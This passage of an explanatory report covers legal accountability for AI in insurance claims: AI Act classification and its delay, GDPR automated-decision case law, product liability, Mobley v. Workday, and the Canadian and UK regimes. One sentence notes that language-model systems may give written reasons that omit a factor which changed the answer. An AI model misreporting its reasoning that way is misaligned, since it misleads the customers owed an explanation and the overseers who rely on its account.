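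The insurer could become the provider of a high-risk system by accident. Its health division might notice that the fraud check's scores predict which customers will be expensive and start using them to set premiums. The fraud check was not high-risk when the insurer bought it, but pricing health insurance is, so the insurer would take on a provider's obligations for a system it did not build and may not be able to document. The original vendor must help by providing information and technical access unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, which gives vendors a reason to include that term in every contract.

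Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's text, a system's intended purpose covers what the provider wrote in its sales and promotional material as well as in the manual, so the process owner should keep copies of that material.

### The postponement

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a part of the Act that already applies, but it depends on a classification that does not yet apply, so applicants will probably struggle to use the article before December 2027.

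The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment itself, justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that starting on time would have raised companies' costs unjustifiably. It is hard to dispute that the standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

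The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), supported simplifying the rules but warned that this must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. According to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026), they wanted to keep the original dates or, failing that, make any delay as short as possible. Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the amendment from the opposite side in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they delay the rules without fixing them.

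The case for delay is much stronger for providers than for deployers, because a provider without standards has to guess what a conformity assessment will require. A municipality that deploys a system doesn't need a European standard to give its recruiters more time or to tell applicants about the ranking.

The delay also allows more systems to qualify for an exemption. Under Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules apply to a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, selling a single unit in time also exempts later units of the same unchanged model. A private employer could therefore buy an old recruitment tool in 2029 and stay outside the rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design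 has not changed, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, has applied since 2018 and applies regardless of a system's category under the AI Act. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

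Companies often argued that Article 22 did not apply to them because a person made the final decision. The Court of Justice limited that argument in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

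The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could be left without an explanation. The lender, which made the formal decision, could not explain the score, and the agency could explain it but would not have to, because it would not count as having made a decision.

This matters for the insurer's fraud check, which flagged 400 claims in a month. Staff refused at least 388 of them. If an outside vendor calculates the flag and decides how to use customers' data for that purpose, its position looks much like SCHUFA's. If the insurer runs the check itself, the ruling does not directly settle the matter, but a review that changes 3% of the results is poor evidence that people make the decisions.

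The 800 claims that the system refuses by itself are a simpler case, because refusing to pay what a policy promises probably has a legal or similarly significant effect. The insurer could argue that automation is necessary for the contract, but that would be hard to defend when staff could check all 800 claims for 16,000 euros a month. Most of the legal problem would go away if people decided whether to refuse these claims and had enough time and authority to disagree with the system.

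### What the customer is entitled to know

In February 2025, the Court of Justice decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the credit agency resisted giving more detail, citing trade secrets.

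The Court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, in a form the person can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the burst pipe claim, the insurer might write that it refused because the invoice was unusually high and the policy was only three weeks old, and that neither factor alone would have led to a refusal.

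The requirement to explain the procedure actually applied is difficult to meet with systems built on language models. Their written reasons can leave out a factor that changed the answer, so an insurer's letter that copies them may not describe the procedure the insurer applied. The builder would have to test the reasons before the insurer used them in a letter.

A trade secret does not automatically entitle an organisation to refuse the request. An organisation that relies on one has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the requester's interest in access against the interest in secrecy. The insurer can hand over the information only if its contract lets it obtain it from the vendor, so the purchasing team should secure that right before signing.

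### Software as a defective product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps people who can show that a product harmed them but cannot show how. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, while the previous directive still covers older products. The revised directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or online. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

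Suppose an AI-controlled valve that should shut off the water during a leak stays open, and a flat floods. The flat's owner normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If the owner can make a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only has to show that a defect, or its link to the flood, is likely, and doesn't have to explain why the model missed the leak. The court then presumes the defect or the link, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption.

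The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, including software developers and makers of components. Importers can also be liable, as can businesses that substantially modify a product outside the manufacturer's control. A company that merely uses a product is not liable under the directive. The directive provides compensation only for certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. The bicycle owner who never received 1,500 euros has suffered a purely financial loss, and would have to rely on the insurance contract.

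The insurer may well find the directive more useful as a claimant, because if it pays for the flooded flat, it can usually take over the owner's claim against the valve's manufacturer.

### Can the supplier be liable as well?

American discrimination law may also apply to suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated based on race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying.

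Workday argued that it only provided tools and that employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed over a traditional part of hiring to Workday, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin distinguished this software from a spreadsheet that an employer sorts and filters itself. She rejected the separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

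In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over can join if Workday's software denied them a recommendation after September 2020. In July 2025 she extended it to applicants scored, ranked or screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. These rulings allowed the claims to go forward but did not decide whether the software discriminates.

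If Mobley's theory succeeds, suppliers will become liable and employers will remain so. The ruling against Air Canada similarly held the company responsible for its chatbot, whoever built it. A European insurer cannot rely on American employment law, but its contract can require the supplier to share the cost of compensation.

### Two regimes that name a person

The AI Act defines a deployer as whoever uses a system "under its authority", so in the insurer's case the deployer is the company. Article 26 does not require it to name a process owner. Australia's standard for government agencies does require one. American bank regulators dropped the term "model owner" in SR 26-2. Canada and the UK name people in different ways.

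| | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | UK Senior Managers regime |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Automated administrative decisions by federal departments | Banks, insurers and other financial firms |
| Person named | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another official whom the department's head names | A manager whom the regulators have approved for a senior role |
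| Main duty | Complete a set list of tasks before and after launch | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area |
| After a failure | Administrative measures inside government | A personal fine or a ban, among other penalties |

The Canadian directive's requirements include publishing an impact assessment, testing for bias, telling people about the automation, explaining decisions and offering a way to challenge the result. The assessment assigns each system one of four impact levels, and a person must make the final decision at the top two. An official can know in advance what the directive requires, but could complete every task and still run a bad system.

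Under the UK regime, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule in an area the manager was responsible for, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. An unexplained error is therefore not enough to make a manager liable. But ignorance of the technology is not a complete defence, because a reasonable manager who can't judge a system would ask someone who can.

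A banking case shows how the test applies when a supplier builds the system. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts. A sister company had built the platform and ran it, but in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. The regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who relied on a vendor's accuracy figure that nobody had tested on local claims would be open to similar criticism.

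A head of claims is not always a senior manager in this legal sense. At many insurers, the approved person would be the chief operating officer or chief executive, who would then want evidence from the head of claims.

### What the head of claims must be able to show

A few duties in the AI Act already apply to the insurer even if the claims system is not high-risk. The insurer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but since the amendment it does not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Insurance law also covers insurers' use of AI, however the AI Act classifies the system, according to *EU AI Act, AI literature and insurance*.

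For its own protection and its customers', the insurer should expect the head of claims to produce:

- the note on why each system is or is not high-risk, and the use it was based on
- the name of a person who can reverse a refusal, and figures on how often reviewers do so and how often they are right
- an explanation of any refusal that the builder has tested against the system's real behaviour
- the record of serious warnings and responses.

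Many of the legal duties fall on the company alone. It must have a lawful basis for automated refusals, answer requests under the GDPR, notify the authorities and pay what it owes. It also pays any fines. Violating people's rights under the GDPR can bring a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the system ever became high-risk, breaches of Article 26 of the AI Act could bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3%. The head of claims can be disciplined or dismissed for a failure that led to such a fine, but only under employment law and the insurer's own rules.

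None of these laws sets a maximum error rate for claims, so the people who run the process have to decide how many errors are too many. An insurer could classify its system correctly, explain every refusal and answer every request on time, and still refuse 80 valid claims a month.
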